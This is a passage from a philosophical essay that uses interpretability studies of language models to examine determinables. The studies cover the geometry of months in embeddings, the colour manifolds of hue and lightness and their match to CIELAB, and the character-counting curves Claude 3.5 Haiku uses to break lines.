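The plateaus refine the earlier conclusion about causes. Engels and colleagues found that the angle, rather than the exact activation, determines the answer. But if a range of angles near Monday's has nearly the same effect, the exact angle is also more specific than the effect requires, and lying in Monday's region is closer to being the proportional cause. Activations within that region differ from one another without representing anything more specific than Monday, so a vehicle can have further determinates where its content has none.

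Gupta and colleagues caution that days were likely to look discrete because the concept has only seven values. They did not test a concept with continuous values, but they name colour as a case for future work. Stable regions around the common colour words would be harder to attribute to the concept itself, because there are shades between red and orange.

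## Months of the year: a shared variable or correlated words

The seven-property reading still needs an explanation for why the circles follow calendar order. Two papers develop the suggestion that neighbouring values occur in similar texts, using the months as a main example. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from how often pairs of months occur near each other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtain a circle by compressing lists of words in which each month is a separate feature.

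### From word counts to a circle

Karkada and colleagues start with word embeddings, which depend only on which words occur near which. They counted nearby pairs among the 25,000 most frequent words in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j occur within 16 words of each other. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ, so the ratio r = Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) measures how far a pair exceeds chance. They convert this ratio to

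M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1),

which is zero at chance, positive above it and negative below it. Training an embedding model roughly amounts to finding a vector for each word such that the dot product of any two vectors equals their M, as far as the number of dimensions allows.

The value of M for a pair of months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so it is about the same for January and March as for June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. The value falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

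A small example with invented numbers shows why the symmetry produces a circle. It uses only January, April, July and October. Each month occurs three times as often as chance predicts near itself, 1.5 times as often near the months a quarter of a year away, and exactly as often as chance predicts near the opposite month. The corresponding values of M are 1, 0.4 and 0.

| | January | April | July | October |
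|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| April | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| July | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| October | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front. The vectors are found from the matrix's eigenvectors, which are patterns of one number per month that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The stretching factors are its eigenvalues. When the rows of a symmetric matrix are shifted copies of one another in this way, waves that complete a whole number of cycles in a year are always eigenvectors.

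| Pattern | January | April | July | October | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Scaling each pattern to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its factor gives one coordinate for every month. The cosine and sine patterns put January at (0.71, 0), April at (0, 0.71), July at (−0.71, 0) and October at (0, −0.71), so the months lie on a circle in calendar order. These two patterns have equal factors because shifting every month by a quarter of a year turns one pattern into the other and leaves the matrix unchanged. The alternating pattern raises January and July by 0.22 and lowers April and October by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues observed this saddle in the real embeddings of the twelve months.

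Symmetry guarantees waves but not calendar order. With twelve months, the largest factor could belong to a wave that goes round five times a year, which would put neighbouring months 150 degrees apart. The slowest wave dominates in the real data because M falls smoothly as the interval grows.

The constant pattern gives every month the same coordinate, 0.67, so it serves as the shared component m in the combined reading. But it exists only because the matrix entries are positive on average. Subtracting 0.45 from every entry would remove it without changing the circle. A component common to all the months can therefore come from word counts alone, and finding one in a network doesn't show that the component represents being a month.

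The predicted circle matches the months' positions in the Wikipedia embeddings and in the language model Gemma 2 2B, except for May, whose name is also a common verb. Karkada and colleagues left May out when computing the principal components of the word embeddings. Gemma also misplaced May when given only the name, but the distortion faded over successive layers when the prompt was "The month of the year is May". A word embedding has one vector for all the meanings of "May", while the later layers of a language model can represent the month.

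The proof covers only word embeddings, so the theory doesn't strictly predict the observed match with Gemma. *Beyond Co-occurence* describes one difficulty in extending such explanations to language models. Long contexts rarely repeat, so each usually appears with only one next word. Different contexts then share no next words from which a model could learn that "red" is more like "blue" than like "circle".

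### Deleting the evidence about pairs of months

If the circle came only from pairs of months, it should disappear when their co-occurrences are removed. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In the experiment, Karkada and colleagues instead set the entries of the matrix M to zero for every pair of months. This test is somewhat gentler, because deleting the sentences would also have removed evidence about how the months relate to other words.

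With embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, the months (again without May) still formed a circle in the correct order, and their dot products closely matched the values the researchers had deleted. An embedding with enough dimensions could reproduce the zeros, but a smaller one keeps only the largest patterns in the whole matrix, which evidently contain the order of the months.

Karkada and colleagues attribute this to seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round, so each month's position can be recovered from the other words that occur near it. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This second test is less independent than it looks, because the researchers chose the seasonal words using a score based on the months' embeddings and calendar order. The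 test with the whole vocabulary involved no such selection.

They also proved that the circle should survive if a hidden variable controls the counts. Let t be the time of year that a passage is about, and let tᵢ be the time of year at which word i is most common. The model assumes that

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero and falls away on both sides, and that words occur independently of one another once t is fixed. Averaging over the year gives

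P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. The symmetry is now a consequence of the model. If g is a cosine wave of height 0.8, for example, two words with the same seasonal centre co-occur 32% more often than chance, words three months apart exactly as often, and words six months apart 32% less often.

Suppose there are N seasonal words, spread evenly over the year. The leading waves' factors, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to N, but the pairs of months always fill only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. If the embedding keeps a fixed number of dimensions, the effect of deleting those entries on the leading waves therefore approaches zero as N grows. The circle also remains in an extended version of the model that adds unrelated yes-or-no attributes to the words.

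### Twelve features in a small space

Prieto and colleagues began with separate features and asked how a network arranges them when space is limited. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words each block contained. The input is a list f of ones and zeros, with separate entries for "January" and "February".

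They then trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into fewer numbers and rebuilds it from them. If wᵢ is the direction for word i, the rebuilt value for that word is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum covers all the other words, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference that superposition causes. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, interference was mainly a cost. Prieto and colleagues show that it helps when words tend to occur together. "Christmas" on its own is rebuilt with a value of only about 0.2, where the correct value is 1, but "December" in the same block pushes the value up. For 81% of the held-out blocks that contain "Christmas", the other words improve its reconstruction. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly infer Christmas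 from a full calendar.

Training often penalises large weights, which further favours sharing directions. The squared weights sum to about d when d words each have their own direction of length one, but only to m when the words are projected onto m shared dimensions. For twelve months projected onto a plane, the sum is 2 instead of 12.

The months have cyclic correlations in WikiText, and the first two principal components of their raw entries already form a circle. The directions that the autoencoder learned for them in a 1,000-dimensional space also formed a circle. The same kind of autoencoder, trained on another collection of web text, arranged the days of the week in a circle. These results give the seven-property reading the explanation of calendar order that it lacked, at least for networks of this kind.

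A linear decoder recovered which months a block contained almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Two dimensions can't encode twelve nearly independent yes-or-no variables, so the twelve month directions must also differ outside the plane of the circle. The seven-property reading predicts the same for the days of the week.

These features aren't quite determinates, though, because a block of text can contain both "January" and "February" even though no date falls in both months. The order of the months in Prieto and colleagues' circle depends on such blocks. If no block contained two month names, neighbouring months would be no more correlated than distant ones.

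The circle also depends on the size of the network's compressed code. In a simpler experiment, Prieto and colleagues generated data for twelve artificial months from a hidden angle and varied that size. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, it gave each month a direction perpendicular to all the others. The months also became nearly perpendicular in the WikiText networks as the code grew, while the rarer Roman numerals were still in an ordered arrangement.

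### What unites the months

Philosophers disagree about what makes the determinates of one determinable belong together, and each of the main answers has a rough counterpart in these networks. The experiments can show which pattern of explanation works for word vectors, but they can't settle the philosophical dispute, since word vectors aren't properties.

Prior holds that determinates are united because each characterises things in the same respect. The best argument for this is that it is hard to describe how two determinates differ without mentioning that respect. For example, a date in January differs from one in July in its time of year. But a part that all the months share equally can't explain their order, just as it couldn't for the days. Massin adds that if a shared part explained why determinates are similar, the remaining parts would have to be completely unlike each other. Otherwise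 they would need a shared part of their own, and so on without end. Massin also doubts that anyone can conceive of what remains of red without colour.

The months in the four-month example share a constant coordinate, which can be removed. Without it, January's dot product is −0.05 with April and −0.45 with July, so the remaining parts are still alike to different degrees. Massin's objection therefore succeeds against a shared component, but it is less effective against a shared variable, on which the months have different values at different distances from each other. Prior's "respect" sounds more like such a variable.

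Such a variable could belong to the determinates or to the things that have them. In *Mellor's Question*, Meinertsen compares these two views of determinables and prefers the second, partly because it doesn't require properties of properties. Karkada and colleagues' model needs something like both, because the time of year t belongs to a passage and the centre tᵢ belongs to a word. Two words co-occur often when both are likely in passages with the same time of year.

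According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clapp and Dosanjh identify a determinable with the disjunction of its determinates. Being in some month is then just being in January, or in February, and so on. The view's advantage is that inheritance and requisite determination follow from the logic of "or". To exclude disjunctions like red-or-round, its defenders require the disjuncts to resemble one another.

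Meinertsen objects that a disjunction explains no resemblance. A thing at 31 °C and a thing at 250 °C are both "at 31 °C or 250 °C", but that doesn't make them resemble each other. In defence of disjunctive properties, Antony points out that "cow or bull" picks out a real common kind, for which German can use the single word *Kuh*. Meinertsen answers that the animals share the property of being domesticated cattle, which isn't disjunctive. A defender can still say that the resemblance comes from the disjuncts and not from the "or", but that leaves open why the disjuncts resemble one another, and the answer may be the determinable.

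Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder comes close to the disjunctive account. Its input has twelve entries for the months and none for "month", and correlations among the twelve are enough to produce the circle. But if Karkada and colleagues are right, those correlations come largely from the time of year, so the same question arises about them. Another problem is that the largest networks tell the months apart at least as well as the small ones do, but their month vectors no longer resemble one another. If a represented determinable had to be a disjunction of resembling vectors, a network could lose the determinable "month" by getting better at recognising individual months.

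Massin holds that determinates resemble one another simply by being what they are. Red and orange need no third thing to make them similar, just as two towns need none to be ten miles apart. Armstrong finds it contradictory that two colours could be alike and different in the same respect. Massin replies that this is contradictory only if the similarity is perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a further objection that resemblances themselves resemble one another, which threatens a regress.

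Vectors fit Massin's description well, since the positions of two vectors fix the distance between them. But Karkada and colleagues' deletion test shows that the months' vectors didn't get their positions only from facts about pairs of months, since other words that vary with the season were enough to position them. Massin can accept this, because brute similarity is a claim about what grounds a resemblance, not about how a network came to represent it. On this evidence, a shared variable explains why the months' vectors form one arrangement, and the distances between the variable's values explain the vectors' order, so nothing else is needed.

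That variable isn't exactly the determinable "month". Prieto and colleagues found "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they co-occur with. Summer could count as a less specific time of year. Skiing isn't a time of year at all, but a model based on co-occurrence would still place "ski" closer to "December" than it places "July". Massin regards determinates of different determinables as perfectly dissimilar, but the words for them can still be associated. Co-occurrence counts measure association, so closeness in an embedding is weak evidence that two words name determinates of the same determinable.

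### Data, network and description

"Variable" can mean something that shapes the texts, something a network computes with, or a coordinate researchers use to describe either. The results support these three senses to different degrees.

The evidence is strongest for a variable in the data. The regular dependence on intervals isn't enough by itself, because phrases such as "from March to April" would produce some of it even if no other word varied with the season. The deletion test is stronger evidence, because the order remains after the test removes the direct effect of such phrases. The proof also supports this interpretation, but it shows only that a hidden time of year would make the circle robust, not that nothing else could.

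It is harder to show that a network represents a variable. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, from value-coding features, which give a quantity such as a coordinate. As an example of value-coding, they trained a network to say in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so correlations couldn't explain the result. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities recovered the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The network was 98% accurate. Its accuracy was 93% when the researchers kept only the part of each city's vector that encoded its coordinates, and 22% when they removed that part.

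They report no such test for the months, and their autoencoder only had to rebuild a list of words. Their definition of value-coding doesn't answer the question either, because it requires only that a linear probe can read the quantity. On any circle, two linear probes can read the cosine and sine of the angle, even if the circle arose from correlations. The months could therefore satisfy both definitions, and Prieto and colleagues suggest that presence-coding features might have value-coding components. The cities differ in that the network needs their coordinates for its task. Llama's month arithmetic does use an ordered variable, but that variable is a number, not a position on the circle of months.

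A variable in the description is the easiest to obtain, because anyone can number any twelve vectors. Karkada and colleagues, for example, assign April the coordinate 4. The artificial months show that a variable can be present in the data and the description without being reflected in the network's geometry. The hidden angle generated the data at every size of network, and the researchers could always number the months from 1 to 12. But in the network with twelve dimensions, the months' directions were all perpendicular, and the distances between them no longer reflected the calendar.

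## Colour: several dimensions of one property

Months differ only in their place in the year, but colours can differ in hue, brightness and saturation. Red and green differ in hue, sky blue and navy in brightness, and vivid red and greyish red in saturation. Colour is also philosophers' standard example of a determinable, so it is a natural case for testing whether a network represents one property with several determination dimensions.

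Johnson calls the determinable colour "single, though complex". (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the phrase as if it were about the determinate colour.) He treats colour as one determinable rather than three because hue, brightness and saturation cannot occur apart. A surface can't have a hue and no brightness, for example. One could write colours in the notation he used for plants, with H for hue, B for brightness and S for saturation, but each capital letter in that notation stood for a separate determinable.

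Black, white and the greys between them are an awkward case for this claim because they have a brightness but no hue. Hue therefore seems to depend on brightness, but not the other way round. One could reply that zero is also a value of saturation, and that hue has no value when saturation is zero.

Determination differs from conjunction even for colour, because having a particular hue is not independent of having a colour. The three dimensions still make an exact colour look like a conjunction of a particular hue, saturation and brightness.

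### Features as metric spaces

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a metric space of possible values. They assume that the activation for an input x is a sum over the features present in it:

Ψ(x) = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

Here ρ is how strongly a feature is present, and v is a unit vector in that feature's subspace. An input that has the feature also has a value z in the feature's metric space. For colour, z might specify an exact hue, saturation and lightness.

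This is very close to Denby's definition of a determinable, although Modell and colleagues don't use the philosophers' terms. Exclusion and requisite determination follow from both definitions in the same way. Modell and colleagues' definition also covers features with a single possible value, which can only be present or absent. The original linear representation hypothesis treats every feature this way.

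Two hypotheses connect the values to the vectors. Under the first, a continuous one-to-one map takes each value z to its vector v. If the set of values is also compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the vectors must form a shape with the same topology as the values. A cycle of hues, for example, becomes a closed loop, possibly bent. For the days of the week, the hypothesis is weak, because any seven distinct vectors satisfy it, including perpendicular ones.

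The second hypothesis concerns distance. It holds that, for values z and z′ close enough together,

cosine similarity of v and v′ = g(d(z, z′)²),

where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. (The cosine similarity of two vectors of length one is their dot product.) Similar colours should therefore have similar vectors, but g can take many forms, and the hypothesis places no condition on very different colours.

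Even so, it implies that the length of any path along the surface that the vectors form is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the values. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Since a vector's similarity to itself is 1, g(0) = 1, and for a small distance d the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d². The two vectors are then about d√(−2g′(0)) apart. The factor √(−2g′(0)) is the same everywhere, so it also relates the lengths of whole paths, which are sums of many small steps. The shortest path between two colours in the metric space therefore corresponds to the shortest path between their vectors along the surface.

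On an ideal circle of hues with radius one, for example, the similarity of two hues at an angle of d radians is cos d, which is about 1 − d²/2 for small d, and the factor is 1. Opposite hues are 2 apart in a straight line but π apart along the circle, and only the distance along the circle matches the distance between the hues. The theorem has no consequences for days of the week, because no continuous path leads from one day to another.

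Modell and colleagues also suggest why the loops and curves in real networks bend into extra dimensions. A linear operation can read a value z from an arc in a plane. If the next layer also needs z², z³ and so on up to zᵖ, a linear operation can read them all from a curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions.

### Hues, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and dates using text embeddings from an OpenAI model, which represents each whole text as a vector. The colour texts had the form "The color of the object is red. What color is the object?" When they reduced the 3,072 dimensions to three, the colours lay roughly around a loop in the order of the colour wheel. The dates from 1 January to 31 December also formed a loop. For the years of the 20th century, they reused the GPT-2 activations that Engels and colleagues had extracted.

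They then estimated distances along each loop or curve by linking neighbouring points, and compared these with a proposed distance between the values.

| Concept | Proposed distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Days apart, the shorter way round the year | Correlation of 0.97 |
| Years | Number of years apart | Nearly perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but distances don't fit |
| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Correlation of 0.99 |
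| Colours | Angle between hues | Match only "weakly plausible" |

The logarithm makes the step from 1998 to 1999 almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year, but they tried this scale only after the simpler one had failed. Any curve that has the years in the right order will fit some scale, so the 0.99 shows that a simple formula works but doesn't confirm a prediction. The other tests also involved a choice, because the text embeddings matched simple distances only after the researchers had reduced them to a few principal components. The components they left out often had clear structure as well. The researchers suspect that similarity of meaning is much richer than the simple spaces they tested.

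The colour test mostly tested hue, because it excluded colour names with low saturation or high brightness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also included lightness. They gave Llama 3.1 8B about 900 hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, in prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color". At layer 19 the activations lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with one circular dimension for hue and another dimension for lightness.

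A hex code doesn't state hue or lightness directly, so this arrangement is not simply a copy of the input. But the prompt leads the model to name a colour next, and the bowl may partly reflect similarities among the names it is about to choose from. (Moving the activation along the hue dimension does change the names.)

### Independent but inseparable

Suppose that a network gives each colour three coordinates,

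(s cos h, s sin h, b),

where h is the hue as an angle, s the saturation and b the brightness. If brightness is statistically independent of hue and saturation, the separability test of Engels and colleagues, which can rotate the coordinates, splits it off and counts colour as at least two features. Johnson expects such independence and still counts colour as one determinable.

The test also doesn't divide colour into the philosophers' dimensions. In these coordinates, hue is an angle h and saturation is a distance s from the centre, and no rotation turns them into separate coordinates. Even if hue and saturation are independent, s cos h and s sin h usually aren't. If all the colours have the same saturation, for example, their points lie on a circle, and knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. With evenly distributed hues, s cos h and s sin h are independent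 only if both are normally distributed. The test would then split the plane into two straight axes, such as red–green and blue–yellow, rather than into hue and saturation. Depending on the sample, it could therefore count one, two or three features.

Like the mixture index, the separability index depends on how often each value occurs. Suppose a network has one coordinate for red or blue and another for light or dark. If light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue are equally common, the coordinates are independent and the separability index is zero. If dark red and light blue each make up 40% of the mentions and the other two colours make up 10% each, the index rises to about 0.28 bits, even though the colours and their vectors have not changed.

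The test's result also depends on the shape of the code. On an ideal paraboloid, the position within the circle of hues fixes the height, so no rotation could make the height independent of the other two coordinates. The test would then not separate brightness from hue, even if the prompts paired every hue with every brightness equally often.

### Latitude and longitude

Engels and colleagues' own example of a separable pair, latitude and longitude, might seem to show what two separate features look like. But by Johnson's criterion latitude and longitude belong together just as hue and brightness do. No place has a latitude without a longitude, except for the poles, which are the counterpart of the greys. Position on the Earth's surface therefore seems to be one determinable with two dimensions, and a test that splits it has not found two determinables. (In real texts the two are unlikely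 to be fully independent. At 55 degrees south, for example, nearly all inhabited places are at the tip of South America.)

The criterion that dimensions can't occur apart is too broad by itself, though. Every physical object with a size also has a shape, and the reverse, but philosophers usually count size and shape as two determinables. Differences in latitude and longitude combine into a single distance between two places, and colours can likewise be more or less similar overall. It is less clear how to add a difference in size to a difference in shape. Johnson treats comparability as the sign that two determinates belong to the same determinable. One could extend this to dimensions by saying that they belong to one determinable if differences along them contribute to one overall similarity.

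In both examples, the size of a difference along one dimension can also depend on the value of the other. A degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator but half that at 60 degrees north. In the coordinates above, two colours whose hues differ by 60 degrees are 1 apart if both have a saturation of 1, but 0.1 apart if both have a saturation of 0.1. These distances don't depend on how often each place or colour appears in a text.

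A statistical test on the values alone can't determine whether two dimensions belong to one property. Latitude and longitude could be statistically independent, even though together they determine the distance between two places. The price of a train ticket and the day of the journey could also be independent, and they have no common measure of distance.

Bhalla and colleagues use a different statistic, which measures how strongly a sparse autoencoder's latents promote or suppress one another's activity. Grouping latents by this statistic recovered separate groups for colour, temperature and political bias. The method is well suited to detecting values that exclude one another, such as hues, whose latents should rarely be active together. But a latent for dark colours could be active with any hue. If brightness and hue are independent, the method gives no more reason to group their latents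 than the separability test does.

An experiment would have to examine how the network uses the dimensions. It could, for example, change hue and brightness separately and then together, and check whether judgements of colour similarity depend on the combined difference. The result might vary with the task. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama about 4,000 pairs of coordinates with a prompt that asked for the country, and described the activations as arranged in a hierarchical tree, so the network had apparently organised the two-dimensional input into categories.

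### Do the distances match human similarity?

If an overall distance unites colour, it matters whether networks have such a distance and whether it resembles ours. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They compared the models with CIELAB, a colour space with axes for lightness, red–green and blue–yellow, in which distances are meant to match the differences people perceive. They took the 18 most common names that 51 English speakers had given to 330 colour chips, then ranked how similar these colours are in two ways, first by the models' activations and then by the chips' positions in CIELAB, and compared the rankings.

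When every colour word appeared in the same set of sentences, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) in the best layers was 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. Ignoring ties, 0.24 means the two rankings agree on 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Simpler word vectors from fastText also reached 0.23. Text alone evidently contains some information about how colours look, but by this measure the larger models recovered little more of it than fastText did.

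In a second test, whose results seem much stronger, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to CIELAB coordinates. For BERT, this map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled coordinates. But they represented each chip by averaging the vectors of the names people had given it, weighted by how often people used each name. Even if the 18 words had perpendicular vectors, the average would preserve this mix of names, and a linear map could recover much of the chip's colour from it. This may be why the smallest BERT model reached 73 points on this test, although its best rank correlation was only 0.08.

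The newest study, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), covers more recent models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It used thousands of colour descriptions in several languages, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night", and compared all the similarities between descriptions with those in CIELAB. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and unrelated arrangements score near 0. On the large sets of descriptions, the scores stayed between about 0 and 0.2. They peaked in the first few layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer.

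English descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while others, such as "dull teal", reached at most 0.10. Loyola and colleagues take this to suggest that perceptual structure emerges mainly when the text names a familiar colour category. However, they averaged the activations over each description's tokens. "Dark green" and "bright green" share a token, so their averages would be similar even if the vectors for different colour words were all perpendicular, and the two colours are also fairly close in CIELAB. Repeated words could therefore explain some of the match, particularly as several models peaked at layer 0, before any processing of context.

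The individual dimensions are easier to find than the overall distances. Linear probes for hue, brightness and saturation worked best between layers 2 and 10, and a probe on Mistral's sixth layer distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy. So a network can encode the dimensions without weighting them as human vision does. Loyola and colleagues argue that a better match with CIELAB predicts better probe results, but only 15 of their 120 correlations were statistically significant.

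These low scores seem to conflict with the loop and bowl that the other researchers found. One likely reason is that Loyola and colleagues compared whole activations, whereas the loop and bowl appear in a few principal components. Descriptions such as "shark skin" and "dull teal" differ in many ways unrelated to colour, which Funkhouser's method excludes. The whole activation can therefore match poorly even if the part that represents colour matches well. However, researchers who choose the components after looking at the data are more likely to find the pattern they expect.

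It is also unclear which standard to use. By hue angle, the distance between navy and a sky blue of the same hue is zero, but in CIELAB they are far apart. Any ranking across several dimensions depends on how much a step in brightness counts relative to a step in hue, which the list of dimensions doesn't determine. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), a study of vision models, instead uses COLIBRI, a model of human colour categories that overlap at their edges. Its survey of earlier work lists geometric colour spaces, similarity judgements, discrete categories and task performance as other standards. These standards can give different results, since two shades on either side of the border between blue and green may look almost the same but have different names.

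Comparability requires only that colours can be ranked by similarity, so a network could satisfy it with a ranking unlike ours. Loyola and colleagues found that a model's colour arrangements for different languages matched each other much better than they matched CIELAB, with scores of 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The models thus seem to order colours similarly across languages, in a way that doesn't come mainly from vision.

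Such an ordering must still be about colour and not just about colour words. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words matched CIELAB less well if they often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", and better if they often modify nouns. If two colour words are close because they appear in similar phrases, their closeness is no evidence of how similar the colours are.

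## Character counts and years: values at several levels of precision

English has words for only a few levels of colour, such as "red" and "scarlet", but one can state a quantity at many levels of precision. For example, one can give a song's release date as a decade, a year, a month or a day, and each of these is a determinate of the one before. Time is continuous, so the series needn't stop at days. The number of characters in a line of text is discrete, so a line may have about 40 characters or exactly 42, but no count is more specific than 42. For both kinds of quantity, one can ask how precisely a network represents the value.

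### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings. The model receives only tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain. It has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. In the main example, each line holds up to 50 characters, the current one has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum." With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line. It gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

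Gurnee and colleagues tested the model more widely by rewrapping prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model placed the line breaks correctly with high probability at every width. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model doesn't seem to represent the count along a single direction. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lie on a curve that twists through about six dimensions, which contain 95% of the variation between them.

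The researchers also trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its latents respond to the count, each over a different range, such as about 35 to 55 characters or about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the counts grow. Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and their strengths closely reconstruct the whole curve of 150 averages, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication by T-Tech, found similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

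Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace that contains it greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the actual count and added the average for a different count. This change, made within the six dimensions at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

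The model can also miscount. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break even when the line's length stayed the same. Some of the components that normally count from the start of the line counted partly from the "@@" instead. The model then acts on the count it represents, even though this differs from the actual number of characters in the line.

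### One operation for every count

The model compares the count with the line width using attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores each earlier token by a dot product and draws mostly on those with high scores. The token at the end of each line represents that line's width on a separate curve from the count's. Before the head transforms them, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two are equal, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25. One head's weights transform the two curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds when a line is nearly full, whatever its width.

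The one-variable reading predicted this kind of operation for the days of the week. In six dimensions, a linear map's effect on six counts with independent vectors determines its effect on the other 144, so it can shift those correctly only if the curve has a suitable shape. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, unlike most highly curved shapes, curves built from regular waves allow this. The actual curve is close to one of these. The evidence that the network uses the arrangement of the values is therefore better for character counts than for weekdays, where the model seems to convert the day to a number first.

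Several heads use different offsets. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of all the heads' outputs distinguishes every value in the relevant range. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary derived from the averages scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

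Measured by vector similarity, comparability holds only locally. The vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are somewhat similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and attribute it to having too few dimensions. With 150 dimensions, each count's vector could be similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, but six dimensions can only approximate that pattern.

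A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the values form a closed loop and the code has five dimensions. As with the months, the best patterns are waves, and five dimensions have room for the constant pattern and the two slowest waves. If all five patterns have equal weight, the cosine similarity of two values θ degrees apart is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

The similarity between two values falls from 1 at zero separation to 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 for opposite values. The values farthest apart are therefore more similar than some closer ones, although distance along the curve still ranks them correctly. This ringing does little harm to the attention heads, because they strongly favour the highest score.

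### Overlapping ranges and exclusion

The ten latents look like coarse determinates of one quantity. A count between 35 and 55 characters is less specific than a count of exactly 42. But a line of 50 characters activates both the latent for 35 to 55 and the one for 45 to 65, which seems to violate exclusion.

Two latents with overlapping ranges can both be active for the same line without violating exclusion, because both descriptions are true of the line. Exclusion applies to determinates on the same level, and overlapping ranges don't belong to one level in the required sense. "Red or orange" and "orange or yellow" are both true of an orange surface, for example. Searle's test for levels would put the two ranges on the same level, since neither implies the other, which is another reason to doubt that test. Exclusion would be violated if two latents with separate ranges, such as one for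 about 20 characters and one for about 100, were active for the same line. The latents' smooth, limited ranges suggest that this rarely happens.

Two overlapping ranges also define a narrower one. A line in both has between 45 and 55 characters, which is a more specific determinate than either range. This determinate is a conjunction of two less specific ones, although determination in general is not conjunction. Funkhouser's model can accommodate this because the overlap of two regions is a smaller region with the same dimension, and the conjunction adds no independent property such as rain.

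If at most two latents were ever active, there would be only 19 possible on/off patterns, ten with one active latent and nine with two neighbours, and each would cover about eight counts on average. The latents' strengths allow much finer distinctions. Suppose the first latent's strength falls steadily from 1 at 45 characters to 0 at 55, while the second's rises from 0 to 1. At 47 characters the strengths are 0.8 and 0.2, and at 48 they are 0.7 and 0.3. The same two latents are active at both counts, but their relative strengths identify the exact count. The latents' combined activity can therefore represent the count more precisely than their individual ranges suggest.

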